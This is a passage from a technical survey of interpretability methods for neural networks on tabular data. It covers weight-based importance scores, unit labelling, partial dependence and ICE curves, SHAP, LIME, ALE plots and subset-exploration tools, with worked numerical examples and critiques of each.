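Reversing a scaled column could remove every input but the top one from a real card. The top input of unit 6 has a weight of −87.07 and a score of about 8.7. Suppose this input averages 0.05 where the unit contributes. If the engineer reversed its scaled column, its score would be 87.07 × 0.95, or about 83. The cut-off for showing an input, 5% of the top score, would rise from 0.4 to about 4.1. The second input, with a score of 3.8, would then disappear. The engineer needs that input, because the combination of the top two accounted for about half of the high-jitter rows.

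Weights also depend on how the tool scales a column. If one faulty reading is ten times as high as the next highest, scaling to the range 0–1 squeezes the normal readings into the bottom tenth, and the network needs a weight ten times as large to get the same effect from them. *Normalization Influence on ANN-Based Models Performance* (Niño-Adan, Portillo and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing each weight by the spread of the original column. This corrects for the scaling, but the result depends on the unit of measurement. Switching a column of lengths from centimetres to inches, for example, would multiply the corrected weight by 2.54.

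### Importance scores from the weights

Analysts often want one importance score per input for the whole network. Two well-known methods calculate it from the weights. With wᵢₖ as the weight from input k to unit i, and vᵢ as the unit's output weight, the scores are

Garson: Σ |vᵢ| × |wᵢₖ| / (|wᵢ₁| + … + |wᵢₘ|)

Olden: Σ vᵢ × wᵢₖ

Both methods sum over the hidden units. Garson's method then rescales the scores to add up to 100%. Olden's method keeps the signs, so a path that raises the output can cancel one that lowers it. Its scores therefore don't change under the exact exchanges described above. For example, splitting a unit with an output weight of 0.8 into two copies with output weights of 2 and −1.2 leaves Olden's scores the same, but Garson's method counts the pair as 3.2, four times as much as the original unit.

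In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested both methods and several others on simulated data, where they knew the true importance of each input. Olden's method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. Garson's method did worst, although it was the most common in ecology at the time.

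But cancellation can also hide the inputs that matter most. Recall the target that is high when exactly one of A and B is high. One unit can detect "A high, B low" and another "B high, A low", each with an output weight of 1. Suppose a third input, C, has a small weight into both units:

| Input | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Garson | Olden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −20 | 49.4% | 0 |
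| B | −20 | 20 | 49.4% | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2% | 1 |

Olden's method ranks the almost irrelevant C first and assigns A and B zero importance. The simulation is good evidence against Garson's method as a general choice, but it doesn't show that Olden's is safe for finding joint conditions, as the chip engineer wants to do.

R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* warns users of Olden's method not to compare its values between models. *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models* (de Oña and Garrido, 2014) shows how much they can differ between training runs. The study used 858 survey responses from bus passengers in Granada, rating 12 aspects of the service, to train 50 sigmoid networks with six hidden units each. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. With Olden's method, and even more with one based on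 derivatives, an input could score anywhere between 0% and 100% depending on the run. Two methods that alter the inputs and measure the effect on the output were steadier for some inputs. Bus frequency, for example, always scored above 70% with one and above 55% with the other. Even so, the rankings as a whole varied too much to rely on a single network.

De Oña and Garrido solve this by averaging each input's score over all 50 networks, which gave similar rankings for all four methods. This works because the input columns are the same in every network. There is no obvious way to average 50 sets of cards, because hidden units have no names that carry over from one run to the next. An average score also describes the 50 networks as a group, so it is little help to a fraud investigator who has to explain the one network that the bank uses.

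*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) uses the network's weights to explain a single prediction. At each unit, the method calculates how much each input contributed to the weighted sum, then multiplies these amounts by the ratio of the unit's output to that sum. It repeats this layer by layer up to the final output. For one area in an old Boston housing data set, the network predicted a price of about $29,060. The contributions add up to that figure and include $71,670 from the number of rooms and −$24,980 from the pupil–teacher ratio.

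These amounts depend on the starting point. Oh's method measures each input from the bottom of its scale, while SHAP starts from the average prediction. In this area, 7.53% of residents had what the data set calls lower status. This input contributed −$8,560 with Oh's method and +$2,140 with SHAP. The two results are compatible because 7.53% is high compared with the lowest value in the data but low compared with the average.

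Oh describes the explanation as unique and stable unless someone modifies the model, but retraining modifies it. Oh also trained a second network to imitate a random forest on the same data, and its predictions correlated with the forest's at 0.97. In this network, the number of rooms lowered the predicted price of the same area. Oh concludes that the forest and the original network work differently. But two networks with different starting weights might also disagree in this way. Oh doesn't report repeated runs that could rule this out, or a test on data with known contributions.

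### One unit, several conditions

Even within one trained network, a unit may respond to unrelated conditions, because it is active whenever its weighted sum is high enough, whichever inputs are responsible. For example, a unit might have a weight of 10 on temperature, 10 on electrical noise in the power supply and a bias of −5. A hot chip with a clean supply (0.9 and 0.1) gives an activation of 0.99, and so does a cool chip with a noisy supply (0.1 and 0.9). If both conditions cause high jitter, the training penalty won't discourage the unit from responding to both, because it penalises a positive unit only for being active on low-jitter rows.

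What the unit appears to detect then depends on the rows in the table. It would look like a detector of supply noise if the engineer tested every chip in a cool room, and like a detector of heat if the supply were clean in every test.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar effect in BERT, a language model. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four data sets through the same unchanged model and looked at the sentences that activated a given unit most. For unit 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each data set on its own suggested a clear meaning for the unit, so the paper calls the effect an "interpretability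 illusion".

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the sets were chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most activated a single unit, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets. Random mixtures of units produced patterns about as often as single units did, in 27 of 33 sets, so a clear pattern was not evidence that the unit itself had a special role.

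Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the data. Each data set covers a narrow range of possible sentences, and the model places similar sentences close together, so the ten that score highest in almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. For 23–30% of word-unit pairs within a single data set, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the unit's activation increased. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four data sets, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

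*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion may not affect language-model units that promote one particular next word. The top examples for each unit studied came from at least two collections of text, but the paper concedes that a unit could still reach its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

These experiments used language models, so their numbers don't carry over to networks trained on tables. But a table from one factory or hospital also covers a narrow range of conditions, and an analyst can run the same check by charting a unit on rows from a second source. Visual Neural Decomposition at least doesn't rely on the ten most extreme examples, since its histograms include every row to which a unit contributes.

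### Looking for diagnoses in TabPFN

Pretrained tabular models remove one source of instability. Everyone who uses the same version of TabPFN has the same weights, so unit 162 in a given layer is the same unit for every user. But its activation for a patient also depends on the labelled rows the user supplies as context.

*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) presents a dashboard that searches such a network for units related to known concepts, such as diagnoses. It uses two measures, saliency and selectivity. Saliency is the normalised mutual information between a unit's activation and a yes/no label, which indicates how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't show the direction of the relationship, so a unit whose activation falls for heart failure can score as high as one whose activation rises. Selectivity is the unit's saliency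 for one concept divided by the sum of its saliencies for all the concepts in the list.

Selectivity therefore depends on how many diagnoses are in the list. Suppose a unit has a saliency of 0.2 for one diagnosis and 0.01 for every other. With 24 diagnoses in the list, its selectivity is 0.2/0.43, or 0.47. With 282, the same unit has a selectivity of 0.2/3.01, or 0.07.

To rule out chance, the tool shuffles whole sets of diagnoses among the patients, keeping each set intact, and recalculates both measures. A unit-concept pair counts as significant only if it beats the shuffled results on both measures, after a correction for the large number of pairs.

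Knauer and colleagues tested the tool on emergency department records from a Boston hospital, using 64 inputs, including vital signs, chief complaints and existing illnesses. TabPFN predicted four outcomes: death in hospital, transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, either of those two, and admission to hospital. After the outcomes were balanced where necessary, each task had between 352 and 7,512 training rows. The concepts were diagnostic codes at three levels of detail, with 24 broad categories, 282 narrower ones and 354 specific codes. The predictions were reasonably good, with AUCs from 0.79 to 0.85.

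The tool examined 192 units in each of TabPFN's 24 layers. Fewer than 1% of them, at most 46, were significantly salient and selective for a concept. One of the clearest was unit 162 in the first layer, which responded to disorders of fluid, electrolyte and acid-base balance. Its saliency was 0.12 lower for volume depletion, a related diagnosis that shares an input column with these disorders. Unit 145, near the end of the network, responded to circulatory diseases in general. Two faster search methods missed the most selective unit-concept pairs, which suggests that an analyst has to check every unit against every concept.

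These results show that some units carry information about diagnoses, but not that TabPFN uses those units to make its predictions. Some of the information is already in the input columns, so a unit in the first layer may just pass it on. A unit that tracks age could also score well for circulatory diseases, because these diseases are more common in older patients. Knauer and colleagues didn't switch off any units to see whether the predictions changed, and they didn't test the dashboard with clinicians.

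They also did not check whether the units keep their meaning with other context rows or at another hospital. The best pairs for deaths in hospital involved cancers, obesity, fluid disorders and circulatory diseases, whereas those for transfers to intensive care involved only mental disorders, including depression. Given Bolukbasi and colleagues' findings, a label from one task at one hospital should count as provisional.

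### Units as prompts for a filter

The cards can still help an engineer decide where to look, even if a unit has no stable meaning. The range filter doesn't use the network, so retraining cannot change the count for a given filter.

Knittel and colleagues use a survey of 4,913 registered US voters, with a vote for Donald Trump in 2016 as the target. The top unit led to a filter for respondents who were sure they had voted, favoured the border wall, wanted to repeal at least part of the Affordable Care Act, were not gay or bisexual, and didn't think the Trump campaign had coordinated with Russia. Of the respondents who matched the filter, 91.3% said they had voted for Trump, and the filter captured 72.1% of all the Trump voters in the survey. Another training run might divide this group among three units or mix it with another group, but both percentages would still be correct for this filter.

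An analyst can only filter for a condition that someone has thought of, though, and a single run may not suggest every condition worth checking. In Knittel's dissertation, networks with four units and a penalty strength of 0.5 revealed the rarest case in eight of ten runs. At that rate, an analyst who trained three networks would have less than a 1% chance of missing it in all three. Units are hard to compare across runs, but the analyst can compare the resulting filters because they refer to named columns. A condition that turns up in most runs is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights, but it may still be an accident of the table, since every run uses the same rows.

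This approach is less useful to the fraud investigator, because counting matching payments cannot explain why the network flagged one of them. To find out, the investigator would need to change the inputs or switch off units, and record what happens to the prediction.

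## How do tools show what one input does to the prediction?

The fraud investigator's simplest option is to change one input of the flagged payment and run the network again. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) demonstrates this on census data, with a neural network that scores how likely a person is to earn at least $50,000 a year. One person with a capital gain of $3,411 had a score of 0.336. Changing the gain to $20,000 and keeping the rest of the row the same raised the score to 0.991, so the whole difference comes from that one input.

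Editing an input shows the prediction only for the values the analyst tries, and a plausible guess about other values can be wrong. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using boosted trees and a table of Titanic passengers. The model predicted that a 37-year-old first-class passenger would survive. Raising the age to 70 doesn't reverse the prediction, even though older passengers were less likely to survive, because of the passenger's class. Lowering the fare from $52.55 to $10 does reverse it.

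### From single edits to curves

A tool can repeat an edit across the whole range of an input and join up the predictions. The result is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. An ICE plot has one such line for each row. A partial dependence plot averages the lines. For input x₁, its height at the value z is

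PD(z) = (1/n) Σ f(z, xᵢ₂, …, xᵢₘ)

where f is the model, the sum runs over all n rows, and xᵢ₂ to xᵢₘ are the other inputs of row i. A curve with 20 points for the chip table needs 20 × 2,049 = 40,980 predictions.

Suppose the model is f = x₁ × x₂ and the table has two rows, with x₂ at 0.2 and 0.8. The ICE lines for x₁ have slopes of 0.2 and 0.8. The partial dependence curve averages them, so its slope is 0.5, which is wrong for both rows. If the lines rise for some rows and fall for others, the average can be flat. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, therefore recommends adding ICE plots to partial dependence plots.

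The What-If Tool also finds a person's nearest counterfactual, the most similar person whom the network puts in the other class. In the census example, the nearest counterfactual for the person with a capital gain of $3,411 was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had a capital gain of $0. The network predicted a higher income for this second person, even though raising the first person's gain also raised the score. The curve for capital gain explains this by showing that the network associates small gains with low income, but not gains of zero, which 90% of the people had.

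The default settings could hide this dip because the tool calculates a curve at only ten evenly spaced values between the lowest and highest in the data. With gains from $0 to about $100,000, the first two values are $0 and roughly $11,000, so $3,411 falls between them. The analyst would have to set a narrower range by hand.

Curves can also reveal faults in the software around a model. Wexler and colleagues describe a researcher who loaded 2,000 rows into the tool to examine a model already in use. The curve for one supposedly important input was flat for every row the researcher looked at, because a bug that nobody had noticed was keeping the input from reaching the model.

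### Dividing a prediction among the inputs

A curve covers one input at a time, whereas attributions cover all the inputs for a single prediction. SHAP calculates them by starting from a baseline and adding the inputs one by one. The amount by which the prediction changes when an input joins is that input's marginal contribution. This amount can depend on which inputs joined earlier, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

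φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S have the row's own values. The contributions of all inputs add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. The chip table's 42 inputs have about 10⁵¹ possible orders, so software has to sample them or use shortcuts.

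For f = x₁ × x₂ again, with a row at (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), the four values needed are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(1, 1) = 1. Whichever input changes from 0 to 1 first adds 0, and the other then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

Two other models produce the same attributions for this row:

| Model | Prediction at (1, 1) | Value for x₁ | Value for x₂ | Prediction if x₁ returns to 0 |
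|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first model needs both inputs, the second adds half for each, and either input is enough for the third. A fraud investigator who sees 0.5 for each input cannot tell whether correcting one would clear the payment, halve its score or make no difference. The investigator could find out by changing one input and checking the new score.

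The baseline is usually an average over many rows. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, fills in each missing input with values from other rows and averages the predictions.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear model to the predictions for altered versions of the row, with more weight on versions close to the original. It doesn't use a baseline. Near (1, 1), the product x₁ × x₂ is roughly x₁ + x₂ − 1, so LIME gives each input a coefficient of 1, while SHAP gives each 0.5. These results don't conflict, because LIME estimates how steeply the prediction changes near the row, while SHAP divides the difference between the row's prediction and the baseline prediction among the inputs.

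The result depends on what counts as close. In the earlier two-unit ReLU network, the output rises with a slope of 2 between 0.2 and 0.6 and then falls with a slope of −1. For a row at 0.55, a very narrow neighbourhood gives a coefficient of 2. A neighbourhood that weights the whole range from 0 to 1 equally gives about 0.74, which isn't the curve's slope at any point.

### Tools that package these displays

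In *Interacting with Predictions*, Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) presented Prospector, an early research system for showing how an input affects a prediction. They objected to reducing an input's role to one rough importance number. Prospector let data scientists explore partial dependence plots, then inspect a single row and change its values. Coloured strips showed how the prediction for that row would respond to other values of each input.

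Gamut (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) displays only additive models, in which each input has its own curve and the curves are the model itself. The prediction is the average plus the height of each curve at that input's value. In a model of house prices, for example, a quality rating of 9 adds $50,000. Hovering over a curve shows the price the model would predict for the selected house if that input had a different value.

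A second view in Gamut shows each input's contribution to a prediction as a bar in a chain, so an analyst can compare two rows. The model predicted similar prices for two houses, $190,606 and $188,620, but quality added $22,295 to the first and took $14,340 off the second. One user noticed that the many small bars at the end of a chain sometimes added up to a sizeable part of the prediction, which a list of only the top inputs would have left out. Hohman and colleagues built Gamut as a research tool to study how 12 data scientists interpret models.

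Google's What-If Tool works with any model that returns predictions. It combines row editing, counterfactuals and curves with charts of the data, and can compare two models or several groups of people. On a laptop, it handled about 100,000 rows with 10 to 100 inputs. To find the nearest counterfactual, it divides each numeric difference by the input's standard deviation and, by default, adds up the differences. The counterfactual is a real row, but it can differ from the original in several inputs at once, some of which may be irrelevant to the prediction.

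The tool is still available but has changed little in recent years. RepositoryStats lists version 1.8.1, from October 2021, as the latest release. Ecosyste.ms shows an update to the code repository in September 2024.

Microsoft's Explanation Dashboard has four tabs, according to Interpret-Community's *Visualizations*. They cover model performance, data exploration, feature importance across the data set, and feature importance for single rows, with what-if edits. Analysts can also define their own subsets of the data. The original version no longer displays anything, and its documentation directs users to a replacement in Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox. In December 2021, Sameki and Nushi announced a broader *Responsible AI dashboard*, which combines several of the toolbox's components on one screen. Kaur and colleagues tested the Explanation Dashboard and the What-If Tool with practitioners,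 and the results were discouraging.

### When two inputs move together

If x₁ = x₂ in every row of a table, the models x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ make identical predictions for all the data, so testing on those rows can't distinguish them. But the partial dependence curve for x₁ has a slope of 1 in the first model and 2 in the second. For x₂, the slopes are 1 and 0. If the models predict jitter, an engineer who trained the second one might report that x₂ has no effect on it.

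Each curve describes its own model correctly, but the engineer mistakenly treats the curve as a fact about the chips. Switching to an additive model doesn't help, because both models are already additive, and Gamut would draw their curves exactly, with the same slopes of 1 and 2.

Importance scores have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles one column and measures how much the model's error grows. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that in a linear regression, the expected growth in squared error depends only on the shuffled input's spread and squared coefficient. So x₁ would score four times as high in the model 2x₁ as in x₁ + x₂.

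Partial dependence plots also use rows that never occur. If x₁ and x₂ each take the same 100 values, a full plot evaluates 10,000 combinations, of which only 100 are in the data. A third model, x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)², agrees with the other two on all the data because its last term is zero in every real row. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1, its partial dependence curve for x₁ starts at 2.17, drops to 1.42 in the middle and ends at 3.17. On the real rows, the prediction rises steadily from 0 to 2. The dip comes entirely from the model's predictions on invented rows, which training did not constrain.

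SHAP can go wrong in the same way because it also mixes values from different rows. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in the old Boston housing data. For a house worth $8,800, a regression with interaction terms predicted $6,000, and SHAP assigned +$448,000 to the tax rate. If the baseline was the average price of about $22,500, the other inputs' contributions must have added up to roughly −$465,000. For one of the mixed rows used to calculate these figures, the regression predicted a price of −$1 million.

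This regression was accurate by the usual standard, explaining 92% of the variation in prices in the test data, compared with 85% for a neural network and 80% for a random forest. High accuracy on real rows therefore doesn't guarantee sensible predictions on invented ones.

Borgonovo and colleagues found that the unrealistic rows created by shuffling had little overall effect on the results for the network and the forest. But the network's permutation importance for access to highways was about 300% higher with free shuffling than with a method that kept the altered rows realistic. The ranking of the main inputs changed less than their scores did.

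### What a histogram beside the curve can show

Gamut draws a histogram of the input beneath each curve, and the What-If Tool shows input distributions in a separate tab. Where the bars are short, the model had little data to learn the curve from, so a steep rise there could come from a handful of rows. In the census data, 90% of capital gains were zero, so most of the curve is based on the other 10% of people.

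But a histogram covers only one column, and two values that are each common may never occur together. *TWICE* (2026), a study of wages, gives the example of a young worker with long tenure. If half the staff in a table are 25 years old with one year at the firm, and the other half are 55 with 25 years, the histograms for age and tenure both have a tall bar at 25. When the partial dependence plot sets tenure to 25 years for everyone, half of its rows describe 25-year-olds who have worked at the firm for 25 years, which is impossible.

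A scatter plot of age against tenure would show this gap. Gaps that involve three inputs are harder to see. For example, three yes/no columns might contain only the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Every pair of columns contains all four possible combinations, so the pairwise plots look complete, but half of the eight possible combinations of three values are missing.

*NObSP* (2026) notes that ICE plots share the extrapolation problem of partial dependence plots, since each line moves one input across its whole range while keeping the row's other inputs fixed. Tools often mark the row's actual value on the line. Near the mark, the altered row resembles the original, but the plot doesn't show how far the input can move before the combination of values becomes unrealistic.

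### Accumulated local effects

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid these distant rows. The method divides an input's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it sets the input to the interval's lower edge, then to its upper edge, and records the difference between the two predictions. It averages these differences within each interval, adds up the averages from left to right, and shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. In the wage example, ALE would change a 25-year-old's tenure only slightly, and never to 25 years.

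With narrow intervals and x₁ = x₂, the ALE curve for the third model, x₁ + x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂)², is a nearly straight line with a slope of 1, without the false dip. But ALE still gives x₁ a slope of 1 in the model x₁ + x₂ and 2 in the model 2x₁. It removes the effect of invented rows, but it cannot show which of two inseparable inputs is responsible for the prediction.

What Apley calls a marginal plot averages the predictions of nearby real rows. Like ALE, it avoids invented rows, but it is worse than ALE because it mixes in the effects of correlated inputs. If the model were 2x₂, the marginal plot for x₁ would have a slope of 2 even though the model doesn't use x₁. ALE would give a slope of 0, because changing x₁ within a row doesn't change the prediction.

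ALE is also fast, because it needs only two predictions per row, or 4,098 for the chip table, however many intervals the analyst chooses. The intervals do affect the result, though. Very wide intervals bring back unrealistic combinations, while very narrow ones contain few rows and produce a jagged curve. As in a partial dependence plot, averaging can also hide differences between rows, in this case rows within the same interval.

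The finished curve is easy to overinterpret because each part of it is calculated from different rows. A curve showing how tenure affects predicted wages may be based on young staff at the left end and older staff at the right, so its total rise isn't a forecast of how much any one employee's wage would grow over 25 years.

Importance scores based on ALE have further problems. *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) points out that ALE curves can be correlated, so the importance shares computed from them don't divide up the variation in predictions exactly. Borgonovo and colleagues tested two ALE-based scores on artificial data in which two of ten inputs had a correlation of 0.9. One score ranked the inputs wrongly. The other didn't account for the correlation, which should have reduced the score for each of the two inputs to about a fifth,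 because the correct score measures only the information found in no other input.

### Moving several inputs at once

Another approach is to change correlated inputs together. *Interactive Exploration of Model Predictions for Multivariate Data* (Sohns, 2026) describes CoFFi, a tool for exploring decision boundaries, where a model's predicted class changes. Sohns first published the method in 2023. For a selected row, CoFFi draws a compact one-row curve for each input beside a map of joint changes.

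To make the map, CoFFi finds the selected row's nearest neighbours, by default 100, half from the predicted class and half from other classes. It then draws a plane through the row along the two directions in which these neighbours vary most. Each pixel represents a full set of input values, and its colour shows the class the model predicts for them. Moving across the map therefore changes inputs in roughly the proportions in which they vary together among the neighbours. Circles mark real rows, projected onto the plane.

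Sohns demonstrates the tool on medical records of 768 women, using a random forest that predicts diabetes. The forest wrongly classified one diabetic woman as healthy. According to the one-row curve for body mass index, an increase of one point would have changed the prediction to diabetes, but an index between 32 and 42 would have moved the prediction back toward healthy. On the map, the nearby diabetes region was only a tiny patch, which suggested a quirk of the model rather than a general pattern.

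The example also shows why an analyst cannot add up one-row curves. Sohns found a point on the map where several inputs differed from the woman's values. Each change alone lowered the predicted risk of diabetes, but all the changes together switched the prediction to diabetes, which could not happen in an additive model.

In a comparison on four data sets, CoFFi's maps showed boundaries closer to the selected rows than those shown by two earlier mapping methods. On the diabetes data, the average distance from row to boundary was 5.07 with CoFFi and 7.18 and 7.56 with the other two. But a flat map can miss the nearest boundary, and Sohns found the maps hard to read with more than about ten inputs. Each map also requires 90,000 predictions. These took less than 0.3 seconds with the models Sohns used, but would take too long for interactive use with some of the leading models on TabArena. Sohns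 has not yet tested whether users read the maps correctly.

### Are Shapley values a measure of importance?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) argues that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of importance, partly because of how missing inputs are filled in. KernelSHAP takes their values from other rows without regard to the inputs it has kept, an approach the paper calls interventional. This creates unrealistic rows, which a dishonest developer can exploit. The paper cites Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real rows but behave differently on the artificial ones, so that the attributions look fair.

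The alternative, called conditional, fills in only values that are plausible given the known inputs. Suppose again that x₁ = x₂, with both averaging 0, and take a row at (1, 1):

| Model | Interventional values for x₁ and x₂ | Conditional values for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 2x₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

In the second model, the conditional version gives x₂ half the credit even though the model ignores it. Merrick and Taly, whose work Kumar and colleagues discuss, regard this as a paradox. But the conditional version is useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a lending model draws on information about race through a column such as postcode. The two versions measure different things, so a chart of SHAP values should be labelled with the one it uses.

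The conditional version also requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Aas and colleagues and Frye and colleagues have developed ways to generate realistic values, which addresses the problem of impossible rows. But duplicate columns can still shift the results. If a model predicts x₁ × x₂ from independent inputs that average 0, each input gets 1/2 at (1, 1). If the table also contains an exact copy of x₂, the conditional value of x₁ rises to 2/3, while x₂ and its copy get 1/6 each. The predictions haven't changed, but x₁ now appears twice as important as the other two columns together.

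Frye and colleagues propose using knowledge of cause and effect to assign credit. If the copy is a result of x₂, their method adds x₂ before the copy in every order and gives the copy no credit. Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions then depend on how much the analyst knows about the causes. That is a real drawback, but an engineer who knows that one column is calculated from another has good reason to use that knowledge.

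Another objection to Shapley values applies even when all inputs are independent. If a model multiplies inputs that each average 0, every input gets an equal share of the product, whatever its value. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the product is 1 and each input gets 0.5, although one is a hundred times the other. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values make sense for a linear model with independent inputs, where each is the input's coefficient multiplied by the input's difference from its average, but neural networks are useful mainly where such a model falls short.

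The baseline is also a problem, because there may be no real case with the average prediction. Merrick and Taly suggest choosing the comparison explicitly, so a fraud investigator could ask why a payment scored higher than a particular approved one. This makes the question clearer, but the Shapley value still averages over many partial changes, so it doesn't give the effect of any single one.

Kumar and colleagues show how a Shapley value can mislead someone who wants a higher prediction. Take the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², with x normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The average prediction is 0. A person at x = 1 has a prediction of 2, so x, the only input, has a Shapley value of +2. Since x is above average and its contribution is positive, the person might try to raise it further. But if they edited x to 2, they would see the prediction fall to 1.

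## How do tools pick out subsets, and what does searching them cost?

A Shapley value describes one row, and a partial dependence curve averages over the whole table. Groups of rows that behave alike, such as chips that fail for the same reason, fall between the two. Visual Neural Decomposition looks for these groups using the contributions of its hidden units. Other tools use filters, similar activations, similar attributions or clusters on a map.

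### Filters and similar activations

A subset defined by a filter is the easiest to interpret. An investigator who selects all night-time payments above $1,000 knows exactly which rows are included and can apply the same filter to next month's data. *ActiVis* averages each unit's activation over a subset, and its filters can use the input columns, the true class, the predicted class or the output score.

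These averages, like those in Tzeng and Ma's drawings, can hide a split between two kinds of row. One researcher at Facebook, where the tool was built, asked for more detail than averages. The developers first tried adding the variance and distribution for each unit, but other researchers warned that these could miss patterns involving several units. So the developers added a map that places rows with similar activations close together. The tool doesn't mark groups on this map, so the analyst must find them by eye. When the analyst points at a subset, the tool highlights its rows on the map, so the analyst can see whether a filter matches a visible cluster.

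The evidence for *ActiVis* comes from three Facebook employees, who each used it on their own text models for part of a one-hour session. One of them noticed that some units never became active and decided to change the training settings. The developers also describe a scenario with a ranking network and thousands of numeric inputs. The user splits each of 50 important inputs into value ranges, makes a subset for each range, and treats a unit as potentially predictive if it is strongly active for only one subset. With five ranges per input and 100 units, the grid would have 25,000 circles, and some would stand out by chance.

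### Groups with similar attributions

Rows with different values can still have similar attributions if the same inputs drove their predictions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) groups rows by this similarity. The method ignores the sign of each attribution and converts each row's attributions into shares that add up to 100%. It then compares how rows rank the inputs, giving more weight to disagreements about important inputs, picks a few representative rows, and assigns every other row to the most similar one. The analyst sees one bar chart per group, along with the number of rows in it. Without the signs, an applicant whose payment record counted heavily in their favour can end up in the same group as one whose record counted heavily against them.

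The groups also depend on the attribution method. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a small network on artificial data in which only input A was informative for half of the rows and only input B for the other half. With LIME, their grouping method divided 2,000 test rows into groups of 953 and 1,047, close to the correct even split. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline row to the actual row, the groups had 610 and 1,390 rows, so at least about 390 rows must have been in the wrong group. The sizes varied greatly with the baseline, and there was no natural baseline for the data. If an analyst reports that a model relies mainly on A for 30% of customers, that figure may therefore reflect the attribution method as much as the model.

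*SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2018) lets the analyst adjust the groups. The tool compresses the attributions into fewer dimensions and applies k-means, which divides the rows into as many clusters as the analyst requests. Bars show the average attribution of each input in each cluster. The analyst can also draw a loop around points on a map to split off a new group.

In one demonstration, an expert examined a network trained on 6,600 credit applications with 37 inputs. Recent credit inquiries and missed payments dominated one cluster, and the age of the applicant's accounts dominated another. The expert then added columns of random numbers and retrained the network. The random columns seemed to matter most in the clusters where no input clearly dominated, and the expert merged several of these clusters to look closer. A network could plausibly have this weakness, but k-means would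 have returned the requested number of clusters even if the rows formed no groups.

SUBPLEX uses the cluster labels to draw the map, so the map can't show whether the clusters are real. The software positions the points around a few reference points from each cluster. It shrinks the distances between reference points in the same cluster by 30% and increases their pull on the cluster's other points by 30%. Some of the white space between clusters therefore comes from the drawing method. Most of the five data scientists Chan and colleagues interviewed about SUBPLEX were sceptical of the layout, and some asked where the axes were.

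*Melody* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) groups rows and inputs at the same time. For tabular data, it first divides the inputs into value ranges. It then merges similar rows and similar ranges as long as the benefit of having fewer groups outweighs the loss of information. Suppose two rows have attributions of (0.2, 0.2) and (0, 0.2) for two inputs. If Melody merges the two rows and the inputs, the summary keeps only the total for each row and each input. Reconstructing the attributions from these totals gives about (0.13, 0.27) and (0.07, 0.13). The first input had no influence on the second row's prediction, but the summary now suggests that it did.

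In a table of 10,459 credit applicants, an analyst used Melody's summary of SHAP values to find two patterns that together covered more than 70% of the applicants. One involved a clean payment record and the other a low external risk score. The paper describes the last step as verification, but the analyst was filtering the same table the patterns came from. Chan and colleagues measured Melody's information loss and speed, and left a user study for future work.

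### Circling a cluster on a map

*Interactive Explanations of Internal Representations of Neural Network Layers* (Nauta, van Putten and colleagues, 2020) presents InterVENE, a tool that describes clusters in terms of the original inputs. It draws a map of the activations in one hidden layer and colours each row by its prediction. The user circles two groups, and the tool fits a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree is a series of yes/no questions about the inputs, with at most three for any row by default.

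A neurologist and a machine learning expert tested InterVENE together on 518 patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. The network used 42 measurements of brain activity to predict whether each patient would recover well, with an AUC of 0.88. They first circled the patients with good and poor predicted outcomes. The decision tree separated these groups with 91.3% accuracy, and its first split used a burst pattern that the neurologist recognized as a sign of an inactive brain.

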